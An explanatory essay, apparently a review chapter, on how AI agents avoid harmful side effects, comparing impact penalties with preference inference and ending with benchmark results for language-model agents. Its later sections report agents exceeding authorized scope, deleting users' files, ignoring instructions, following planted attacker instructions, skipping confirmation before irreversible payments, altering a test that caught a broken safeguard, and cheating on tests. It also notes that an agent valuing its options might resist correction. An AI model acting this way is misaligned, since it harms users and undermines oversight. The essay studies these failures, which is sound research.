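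These systems don't simulate how a scene came about, and they make some errors that simulation is meant to prevent. For example, a coffee mug that someone happened to leave in the fridge can mislead Ramachandruni and Chernova's system. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) lists four considerations behind household arrangements: practical use of space, convenient habits, keeping related things together, and common sense about what belongs where. A mug beside the kettle fits all four, and a robot would need to find out which one matters to the owner before moving it.

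Other researchers still rely on watching people. In the main experiments of *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model is given several demonstrations of a user's earlier behaviour along with the current task, and picks the relevant preference from a fixed list. This avoids reconstructing unobserved behaviour, but the robot must have observed Alice walking around the vase.

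## The argument for inference over penalties, premise by premise

A tidying robot has to learn its owner's preferences, because putting things where she wants them is its task. A robot that only has to avoid doing harm might manage without them, since its designer could penalize change in general. The case for inferring preferences anyway depends on three premises:

1. A harmful side effect is a change that people disvalue, so a robot must know what people value to avoid causing one.
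2. People's choices, including the rewards they write and the state in which they leave a room, reveal what they value.
3. The reward functions that the robot considers include one close to what people value.

If all of these are true, a robot can work out which changes matter and doesn't need a penalty on the others.

### Avoiding harm without knowing what is harmful

Researchers who favour penalties can accept the definition in the first premise. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, suggested that a negative side effect is one that reduces the potential value for the true reward, which the agent doesn't know. But this definition doesn't imply that the agent has to learn the true reward, just as a guest who doesn't know which ornaments her host treasures can keep them all safe by touching none of them.

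The guest's method fails once her host asks her to clear the table. Shah lists three desiderata for an impact penalty. It should prevent catastrophe under every reward it is meant to work with, allow the agent to do what we want under at least one of those rewards, and be value-agnostic, so that nobody has to build human values into it. Shah worries that no weight on relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP) satisfies both of the first two. A low weight would permit catastrophes, a high one would prevent useful work, and one in between might do both.

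The example of Alice's room supports his point. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent could still earn the full reward for its task. This method doesn't require a hidden performance score. The highest weight at which the robot in Alice's room still reaches the door and throws out the dead flowers is just under 4, and at that weight it walks over the vase.

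However, the same experiments include a case where one weight was enough. The agent has to collect coins, which disappear for good, and it can save time by pushing the boxes in its way against walls, where they get stuck. With two boxes, the agent collected every coin and left the boxes free, because the coins were its whole reward and trapping a box would have saved only a few steps. A single weight would also work in Alice's room if throwing out the flowers were worth 5 points instead of 1, since any weight between 8 and 10 would then lead to the plan she wants. A penalty can therefore separate wanted changes from harmful ones if the wanted changes earn much more reward, but it fails when they earn little and the harmful shortcut is convenient.

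The case for staying value-agnostic is that a robot can be wrong about what people value. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grids by giving the agent a new goal after ten steps and scoring it on that goal both before and after the change. In one grid the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth. When the hidden goal penalized these side effects, the AUP agent outscored an ordinary agent by 472 points in one grid and 495 in the other. Losing 2 points a step forever comes to 500 at their discount rate, so nearly all of each gap comes from points the ordinary agent kept losing after the side effect. When the hidden goal instead rewarded the side effects, the AUP agent scored only 2 and 20 points lower than the ordinary agent, because it had only postponed them and could still cause them later.

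This is an advantage over a robot that has confidently learned the wrong preference. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the large gaps are less impressive than they look, because AUP was built to pass these tests. When they also tried 1,000 random goals, AUP did better on 78 per cent of them in the grid with the crate, but on only 49 per cent in the grid with the person, and they were unsure why.

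RLSP gives up value-agnosticism so that the robot can make the changes people want. But one reader asked Shah what would prevent catastrophe in an AI system that used RLSP. Shah replied that this depended more on the rest of the system, and that he hadn't meant RLSP as a drop-in replacement for impact penalties. If he had to answer, he said, RLSP would be part of an AI that follows human norms and therefore does nothing too crazy. He added that RLSP doesn't solve any of the theoretical problems with building such an AI. His aim was to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about people's preferences without giving them more work.

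Besides status quo bias, Shah gave another reason not to maximize the inferred preferences alone: without a good model of people's mistakes, a robot can't do better than the people it learned from.

He concedes much in his answer. The first premise is too strong, because a robot can avoid many harms without knowing that they are harms. It needs to know people's values when a change they want and a change they would hate seem equally large to it, and even then it may need some other protection against the worst outcomes.

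### From choices to values

IRD and RLSP use very different evidence, but Jeon and colleagues fitted both to their formula for choosing from a set of options, called reward-rational choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop. When the evidence is the state of a room, the options are all the states she could have left it in.

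Jeon and colleagues had to modify RLSP slightly to fit their unified formula. In their version, the value of a state to Alice is the average reward of all the histories that could have led to it, whereas RLSP adds up the probabilities of those histories. Suppose Alice passes the vase five times and is indifferent to it. RLSP gives the vase a 3 per cent chance of surviving, while the unified formula gives it 50 per cent, because she finds a whole vase and a broken one equally good. A robot that finds the vase whole would then be only 67 per cent sure that she cares about it, compared with 97 per cent under RLSP. The unified formula treats the state as reflecting a choice, but it ignores how many chances she had to choose otherwise.

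Both versions assume that people's choices tend towards what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could learn without this assumption. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The robot has to work out both parts from her behaviour, which they supposed it already knows perfectly, so further observation can't help.

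Suppose Alice always walks around the vase. Each of these explanations predicts everything she does:

| What Alice wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| The vase to stay whole | She plans well |
| The vase to break | She reliably does the opposite of what would serve her |
| Nothing | She follows the same routine whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | At each step, she does what she likes best at that moment |

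A similar reversal works in the Boltzmann model. If breaking the vase lowers Alice's reward by 5 points and $\beta$ is 1, she takes the detour about 95 per cent of the time. Reversing the signs of $\beta$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the model depends only on the product of the two. We therefore couldn't distinguish these two versions of Alice however many detours we observed.

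Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every way of behaving. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning disappear if the robot watches a person in more environments. For instance, Alice might take the detour because she likes the carpet there, and the robot could find out by watching her in a room without carpet. But watching her in more rooms doesn't reveal whether she is pursuing her aims or defeating them.

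The robot's loss could be large, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could have lost. Armstrong and Mindermann took this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, and it sounds simpler to say that Alice wants the vase whole than that she always defeats herself. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any such program contains enough information to work out Alice's behaviour, so a few more lines can convert it into a description of a planner that always produces that behaviour and a reward of zero. This absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest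 one possible.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds only a few lines to the program, so a robot that prefers short programs has almost no reason to believe that Alice wants the vase whole rather than broken.

They proved both results on the condition that the programming language can express these few operations briefly. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such details. They added that people disagree, within and between cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and that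 nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from biases in thousands of years of trying.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered this "no reason for despair." People constantly judge what others want and where they are irrational, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A robot could have such assumptions too, but somebody has to supply them, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

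IRD and RLSP already assume that a person is more likely to choose better options. This rules out an Alice who defeats her own aims or ignores them. Jeon and colleagues' justification of the Boltzmann rule doesn't remove the assumption, since it starts from a person who gets within some margin of the best reward and so is already pursuing it. Asking Alice doesn't remove it either, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she usually says what she means.

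The second premise holds in a weaker form: choices reveal values to an observer who already knows roughly how people go wrong. Designers of a household robot can dismiss the possibility that Alice is trying to break the vase and failing every day. Ordinary mistakes are a more practical danger, because the Boltzmann model treats them as random. Suppose she would be a point better off without the dead flowers but has forgotten them every day for a week. The model gives a probability of about one in 10,000 that she would leave them there on all seven days if she wanted them gone, and about one in 130 if she were indifferent. The robot therefore becomes 99 per cent sure that she doesn't mind them.

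Some researchers build particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to prefer immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also saw promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and adapting it to fit a person whose mistakes follow a pattern. This method too relies on normative assumptions, but weaker ones.

An impact penalty avoids the theorem because it never infers values. Its designer still has to judge whether the penalized robot is behaving well, but she can rely on assumptions she shares with other people without writing them down.

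### A true reward among the candidates

Even an observer with a perfect model of Alice's mistakes can only choose among the reward functions it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. That robot probably has no good reward function among its candidates.

The colours on their maps show how badly this could go. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, a target must be worth as much as a lava cell and a grass cell combined. Suppose the robot infers from Alice's proxy that targets are worth +1 and grass is worth −0.2. It then concludes that lava is worth +1.2, more than a target, although it has never seen lava. Risk-averse planning doesn't help, because every candidate reward that makes targets good and grass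 bad also makes lava good. With a separate feature for each terrain, IRD would have left the value of lava uncertain.

They also acknowledged that IRD uses a simple model of designers' mistakes, which assumes, for example, that the mistakes are independent. Suppose Alice writes separate rewards for three training rooms, each with a vase on the direct route, and leaves out the vase every time. In the earlier example, one such omission favoured the hypothesis that she doesn't care about vases by about 19 to 1. If the three omissions are independent, the odds multiply to more than 6,000 to 1. But someone who isn't thinking about vases in the first room probably won't think about them in the third. If the robot allowed a 10 per cent chance that she had overlooked vases throughout, the odds would be only about 7 to 1. The robot can't determine the likelihood of a shared oversight from the three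 rewards, so the designer of the inference has to estimate it.

In RLSP, poor features cause a different problem. If the reward can be any function of the state, the robot may infer a useless reward of 1 for the observed room and 0 for every other state, which Deep RLSP avoided by learning features separately. A robot that maximized this reward would avoid changing anything. The reward is a crude impact penalty that uses the room as the robot found it as the baseline and counts every change equally. Without features that limit what Alice might plausibly care about, inference from the state of the world can therefore produce the kind of penalty it was meant to improve on.

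Values can therefore enter through the choice of features without anyone noticing. Shah wasn't sure whether good features are more like facts about the world or values. "Number of broken vases" seems a natural way to describe a room, but perhaps only because people already care whether vases are broken. A capable system will probably learn natural features without help if they are facts, but if they are values, somebody has to provide part of what the system is supposed to infer before the inference starts. Shah also considered RLSP fragile, because slight errors in its features or its model of the world can lead to large errors in the reward it infers.

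Krakovna and colleagues objected that methods like RLSP make more work for the designer, who has to supply features. A penalty on lost options avoids this work, but it still needs a way to tell states apart, which was the difficulty with the spinning fan.

### Acting before the goal is known

Inference and penalties could both contribute to a problem described by Turner and colleagues, though the argument so far treats them as rivals. An agent has a probability distribution over possible rewards, and a person will later tell it which one is true. Turner and colleagues compared the agent to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before its customers arrive. Until the agent learns its goal, it should earn as much reward as it can on average and also stay able to pursue whichever goal it is given.

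If the agent has the same probability $p$ of learning the true reward at each step, it does best by maximizing:

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_i)\Big]$$

$\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions, and $V_R^*(s_i)$ is the most reward the robot could get from its current state $s_i$ if it learned that $R$ was the true reward function. $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state it would be in if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The formula closely resembles AUP, with $p/(1-p)$ as the penalty weight, but the weight now depends on how soon Alice is likely to correct the robot. It is 1 if she will probably do so within about two steps and 0.11 if she will take about ten, because the longer the robot has to act on its current guess, the more that guess should count.

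The baseline in this formula has no effect on what the agent does, because the agent cannot change what would have happened otherwise. This may be why Turner and colleagues still called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science." They also did not derive AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to the problem. The formula also assumes that the robot learns nothing about the reward until Alice reveals all of it, and that she will still be able to reveal it. An agent that values its own options might prevent people from correcting it.

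Krakovna and colleagues had reached a similar result two years earlier. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for every future task it could still complete, such as putting flowers in the vase. They treated reaching each possible state of the world as a task, and all these tasks as equally likely.

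This gave the agent a reason to take the sushi off the conveyor belt, since a customer who eats a dish makes future tasks with that dish impossible. To prevent this, the method adds an imagined second agent that starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. In a world without chance events, this provides the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. The exact version of the method avoided side effects and interference in every environment where it could be run. A neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per attempt in a puzzle with three boxes.

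### A penalty with Alice's preferences in it

Treating all future tasks as equally likely sounds neutral, but it is an assumption about people. It means that Alice is as likely to want the vase broken as whole. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the probabilities of future tasks from human feedback instead. The room with the dead flowers shows what this could achieve. Suppose the robot has learned a 90 per cent probability that Alice will want the vase whole and the flowers gone, and a 10 per cent probability that she will want both left alone. The penalty for each plan is now the total probability of the tasks it makes impossible:

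| Plan | Reward | Loss if all four outcomes are equally likely | Loss with learned probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the vase, leave the flowers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Around the vase, bin the flowers | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Over the vase, leave the flowers | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Over the vase, bin the flowers | 7 | 0.75 | 1 |

No weight leads to the plan Alice wants if the probabilities are equal, but any weight between about 2.2 and 10 does if they are learned. Using learned probabilities could also solve the sushi problem, since an agent that knows customers want to eat their food has less reason to save it for other purposes.

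Hadfield-Menell has made a similar connection starting from inference, saying that IRD gives a probabilistic meaning to "reasonable" reward. To build a penalty that preserves the ability to satisfy reasonable rewards, a designer needs some way to decide which rewards are reasonable. AUP draws its auxiliary goals at random, but she could draw them from the IRD posterior, which excludes goals that conflict with the reward she wrote. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a combination in the other direction, using their extra reward as the prior for a reward learned from people, so that the agent would start out cautious and need less human input.

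The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the learned probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human oversight alone, because this would depend on how varied its training was and how well it generalized. If Alice is drying the flowers for a wreath, a robot with the learned probabilities will probably throw them out, whereas one with equal probabilities and a weight above 4 would leave them alone. Turner and colleagues suggested that existing penalties work reasonably well whatever the distribution over rewards, which matters because people find this distribution hard to specify. This is a good reason to use a penalty when the robot knows almost nothing about Alice, but it becomes weaker as the evidence accumulates.

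### How much a reward written in advance can convey

A result from March 2026 suggests that the evidence may have to accumulate while the robot is acting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes. As in IRD, the designer wrote the reward without knowing the environment the agent would act in.

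The paper compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a reward chosen without any knowledge of what people want would rearrange the world in pursuit of it, and would probably ruin it for them. The paper calls an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these two levels. The main theorem gives the information a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

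$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\Big)$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward that results from maximizing the best reward function chosen in ignorance. The divergence $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, one with each of these chances of heads, and is large when safe outcomes are rare. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is low, the agent probably can't reach a single safe outcome that the designer specifies, so she has to specify many alternatives.

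The size of the bound depends heavily on these numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given outcome, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, less than most photo files. But for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, the paper estimates that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them.

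The theorem also assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of the others. The agent would then learn nothing about the next broken vase from finding out that Alice minds this one, a problem that features are meant to avoid. A second theorem in the paper lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. If the groups were as broad as "vase whole" and "vase broken", and the agent could always reach at least one of them, the bound in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2 bits. The paper argues, however, that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so grouping them may help very little. Whether grouping helps therefore depends on how broad the groups can be while containing only equally good outcomes, and that again depends on the choice of features.

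The theorem can still apply to IRD. Nothing a robot calculates from the proxy can contain more information about the true reward than the proxy did. The bound applies to a robot that turns its posterior into a single score for each outcome and maximizes that score, whether it computes the score by averaging or by taking the worst case against a reference point fixed in training. It doesn't apply to a robot whose reference point is to stay where it is, because that reference point depends on the environment the robot is in.

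RLSP also falls outside the theorem, as do relative reachability and AUP. RLSP infers the reward from the room the robot will act in, and the other two measure lost options in the actual environment. The result therefore counts against fixing a reward in advance and doesn't favour inference over penalties. One of the paper's remedies is close to a penalty. The paper proves that, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy can improve on the safe but useless starting point if a strong enough constraint keeps the agent near uninformed behaviour. The proof doesn't establish how strong the constraint must be, and the paper notes that constraining the agent also limits how useful it can be.

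The paper instead proposes to keep updating the reward while the agent acts. The designer could correct the agent as she watches it, the agent could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn what she wants directly from the environment. The paper leaves open under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe.

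## Whether knowing preferences prevents side effects in language-model agents

If a robot breaks the vase because it doesn't know what Alice wants, as the case for inference assumes, then an agent that already knows a great deal about what people want should cause few side effects. Researchers can now check this prediction with language models. They are good candidates because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they like and what upsets them, and many people now let them send email, change calendars and edit files. These agents run neither IRD nor RLSP, so their behavior is evidence about the idea behind the two algorithms, not about the algorithms themselves.

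### What language models know about preferences

*Inferring the Unspoken* roughly measures this knowledge in simulated household tasks. Some tasks test preferences about where things belong or how to handle them, such as keeping perishables in the fridge, and others test preferences about the order of the work, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. Given only an instruction and a description of the scene, GPT-5.5 named the user's preference correctly in 82 per cent of the tasks about placement and handling, but in only 19 per cent of those about order. General knowledge about people therefore helps a lot with the first kind of preference but very little with the second. With three examples of the user's earlier behaviour, GPT-5.5 got 92 and 78 per cent right. Models that had to work from video did much worse. Even with the examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 63 and 52 per cent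 right.

The benchmark also measures how well a model uses the information it has about a user's preference. The table gives the average number of edits needed to turn GPT-5.5's plan into one that follows that preference.

| What GPT-5.5 received | Placement and handling (plans of about 16 steps) | Order (plans of about 36 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and a request for a plan | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Examples and a request to state the preference before planning | 2.4 | 12.5 |
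| The correct preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

The model had the same evidence in the first two rows, so the difference between them comes from how it used that evidence. In the last row it had nothing left to infer, yet its plans about order still needed almost ten edits. At worst, these errors make a simulated agent do the chores in a way the user wouldn't, so they aren't side effects. But they show that an agent can have enough information about a preference and still not act on it.

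### Permission and preference

Authorization is what the user has permitted, and a preference is what she would like. The two usually agree, but there are hard cases where she has permitted something she wouldn't like, or would like something she hasn't permitted.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. The agent replies to the client, then adds a comment to her company's internal ticket about the same fault. She may well be glad of the comment, but she didn't ask for it. Now suppose she tells the agent to apply this month's payment settings and just push them through. The settings send about \$1.2 million to an account that nobody has verified, a payment she has permitted but will regret.

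An agent that inferred Alice's preferences correctly would add the comment and hold back the payment. An agent that went only by what she had permitted would leave out the comment and make the payment, so neither standard is always stricter. Permission has the practical advantage that an outsider can check it against a record of what Alice said, without needing a theory of what she values.

### Unauthorized changes in office tasks

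*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that tests agents against permission. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, built from 47 templates. For each task, the researchers specified the starting state, the conditions that count as success, and the set of changes the user has authorized. A program records every change the agent makes, replays these changes on the starting state to check for success, and then removes the authorized ones:

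$$\text{CD}(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$W(\tau)$ is the set of changes in the run $\tau$, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorized, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds only one more, marking an email as read while handling it. Any other change in $W(\tau)$ counts as "collateral damage" (CD). The judging doesn't use a language model.

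This check avoids two of the decisions that impact penalties require. It needs no baseline, because it looks at the agent's own actions instead of comparing two states of the world, and no measure of how large a change is, because a change is either in the authorized set or not. However, somebody has to write down what is allowed for every task. That list is much shorter than a list of everything forbidden, but it leaves out harmless extra changes that the user would have liked.

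Eleven models attempted each task once, which gave 2,211 runs. They included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each task contained one of four traps:

| Trap | Example of a request | Unauthorized change | Share of runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward a colleague's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two with that subject | Forwarding one of them without asking | 38.8% |
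| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request, when the inbox also holds an older one and a lookalike | Replying to the wrong email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a meeting that includes outside partners | Sending the partners new invitations | 6.5% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on the linked ticket | 11.0% |

Overall, agents caused collateral damage in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in about half of those runs someone outside the workspace could see it. The average rate for the three traps without ambiguity was 8.4 per cent. Targets that belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, led to damage about twice as often as targets that stood alone or only involved outsiders.

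Agents caused collateral damage in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the goal. Ambiguous tasks have no success conditions, because the right first move is to ask a question, so this figure counts every run on them as successful. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, agents caused collateral damage in 4.1 per cent of successful runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.2 to 6.4. A test that checked only the final result would still have passed the runs with damage.

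How often an agent finishes its task is a poor guide to how often it causes collateral damage. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 caused collateral damage in 7.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

### Ignorance or carelessness

In the ambiguous tasks, the agent doesn't know which of two emails the user means, and it couldn't learn this by reading about people in general. As with the robot and the lava, avoiding side effects depends on how the agent acts while uncertain. The researchers had told every model to ask a short question instead of guessing, but the models made a change before asking in 192 of 495 runs. They did so in 76 per cent of ambiguous tasks involving a series or thread, against 11 per cent of those where the target stood alone, so they may often have failed to notice the ambiguity. They may instead have noticed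 it and ignored the instruction, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which.

The unambiguous tasks account for the other 145 runs with collateral damage. In 85 of them, the agent also failed the task. Many of these are probably plain mistakes, such as replying to the wrong email, which fails the task and reaches the wrong person. In the remaining 60 runs, the agent did what the user asked but also caused collateral damage. These runs are the most likely to involve an agent misjudging what the user would welcome, and they make up less than 3 per cent of all runs.

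Some users might have welcomed the extra changes. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six cases, the majority considered the change authorized, while the benchmark counted it as damage. The volunteers had no clear majority on the remaining 28. Permission is easier to check than preference, but people often can't say exactly what it covers.

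The researchers also changed only the instructions on 115 of the tasks, telling three models to stop and ask before making any change that would reach outsiders or affect something the user hadn't named. This reduced collateral damage by 52 to 71 per cent. The new instructions contained nothing about what any user wanted, so much of the original damage can't have come from ignorance of preferences alone.

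However, the models also completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks. Some of this loss occurs because the test ends when the agent asks a question, without answering it. But the trade-off resembles the choice of the penalty weight $\lambda$, where more caution also means less useful work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of collateral damage, 5.5 per cent, and the highest rate of unnecessary questions on unambiguous tasks, 17.3 per cent.

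### Deleted files

The damage in SABENCH is simulated, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports about coding agents and the files on people's computers, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and the rest describe weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44 per cent involved overwritten files, 39 per cent deletions and 17 per cent leaked secrets. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome is known, the user could not fully recover the files in 40 per cent of cases.

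Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports, many of which had several. The model's own behaviour contributed to 168:

- It pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to rename.
- It went beyond the scope of the task in 50. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, and deleted all the project's code.
- It ignored an explicit instruction in 38, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context during a long session.
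- It misused a tool in 27. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line reads that character as the home directory's name.
- It followed instructions that an attacker had planted in 21.

Few of these failures seem to come from ignorance of what people value. Language models don't need to be taught that people want to keep their home directories, and when an agent ignored an instruction, the user had already said what they wanted. Going beyond the scope of the task comes closest to a misjudged preference. But the reports can't show how common each kind of mistake is, because the categories describe what agents did rather than what they had inferred about the user, and because people are more likely to post about spectacular failures than dull ones.

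The surrounding software contributed to 218 reports and the user's review to 105. Programs that ask for approval usually show the user a command but not its effects, and after hundreds of requests many people approve everything. Any method that relies on asking the designer could have the same problem, because her permission means little if she couldn't tell what she was permitting.

Zhong and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to separating ignorance of preferences from ignorance of consequences. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as tidying up or checking the code, did hidden damage. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, let the damage happen in ten of them. In the other, it inspected the program and asked the user before running it. The researchers then ran the agent on a file system that listed every created, changed or deleted file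 after each command and let the agent undo the changes. They didn't tell it to look for damage, but it undid the harm in eight projects without help.

In those eight, the agent could already recognise damage that the user wouldn't want, but it lacked an accurate picture of what the command would do. RLSP also needs that picture before it can infer anything. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for that kind of task. Knowing more about this particular user might have helped in these cases. The projects had at most 41 lines of code and the researchers tested only one agent this way, so the split of eight to three is only suggestive.

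Information about consequences doesn't guarantee caution either. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labeled every tool in a simulated office with its effect. The label "destructive" covers anything an agent can't undo, including sending an email. Like relative reachability, it is based on irreversibility, but the agent may go ahead if the user confirms the action. Before training, a small open model made 94 deletions and sends without the required confirmation in one set of test tasks. Training taught such models to ask first, but the habit depended partly on the tools' names, and the models lost much of it in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. Adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

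An agent can recognize a limit and still cross it. In simulated cyberattack tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

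The prediction therefore fails in its simple form. These agents know enough to recognise many side effects as harmful, but still cause them because they misjudge a command, overlook an ambiguity or disregard a limit. This shows that an agent needs more than knowledge of people's values to avoid harming them, but it doesn't refute the premise that harm is what people disvalue.

### Permissions that outlive their occasion

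Learning more about a user can also make an agent more dangerous. Many agents now keep notes about their users from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent loaded this note and was given a task with much higher stakes, such as the \$1.2 million payment. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9.

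The table shows how often agents took an irreversible action without checking with the user, in 100 everyday non-coding tasks. Some agents had the full transcript of the earlier chore instead of the note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
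| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The first column is the best evidence for the original prediction. When the danger was visible on inspection and the agent had instructions to be careful with risky actions, most of these models almost always checked. Adding one true fact about the user, that she had found a question annoying, removed much of this caution.

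The agents' mistake was to treat a remark about one chore as a general rule. Suppose Alice loses 1 point to irritation each time an agent asks her a question, and one action in a hundred goes wrong. If a mistake in a clean-up would lose her 5 points, asking first prevents an average loss of 0.05 points, so she would rather the agent didn't ask. With the same preferences, she would want it to ask before a payment where a mistake would lose her 100,000 points, because asking prevents an average loss of 1,000. An agent that interpreted her remark in light of the chore, as an IRD agent interprets its reward in light of the training environment, would not take it as permission to skip the question about the payment.

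Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways the context gets lost. First, the agent may write a note that is too broad, such as that the user doesn't want to confirm deletions. If acting without asking is safe only in the original context $c_0$, an agent that follows such a note everywhere will do harm with probability $P(x \neq c_0)$, the share of later situations $x$ that differ from $c_0$. A judge model rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Second, the agent may interpret an accurate record too broadly. The transcripts contained the whole exchange about the chore, but they still made every model in the table less careful.

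The same thing happened with a useful habit. Agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then encountered a correct test that had detected a broken safeguard. Opus 4.7 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault in 77 per cent of cases with its own notes, against 12 per cent without them. On another benchmark, whose tests an agent could pass only by cheating, notes raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29 to 74 per cent but hardly affected Fable 5. Newer models were less prone to skip confirmation, but on this benchmark notes affected the newer Sonnet and Opus models more than the older ones.

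Liang and colleagues wrote these scenarios to provoke the failure, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens to real users. They suggest that an agent should record who gave a permission and on what occasion. This may not be enough, because notes that the judge rated as narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79 per cent of episodes, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. They also propose training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high, but they have not yet tested whether this would make the models more careful.
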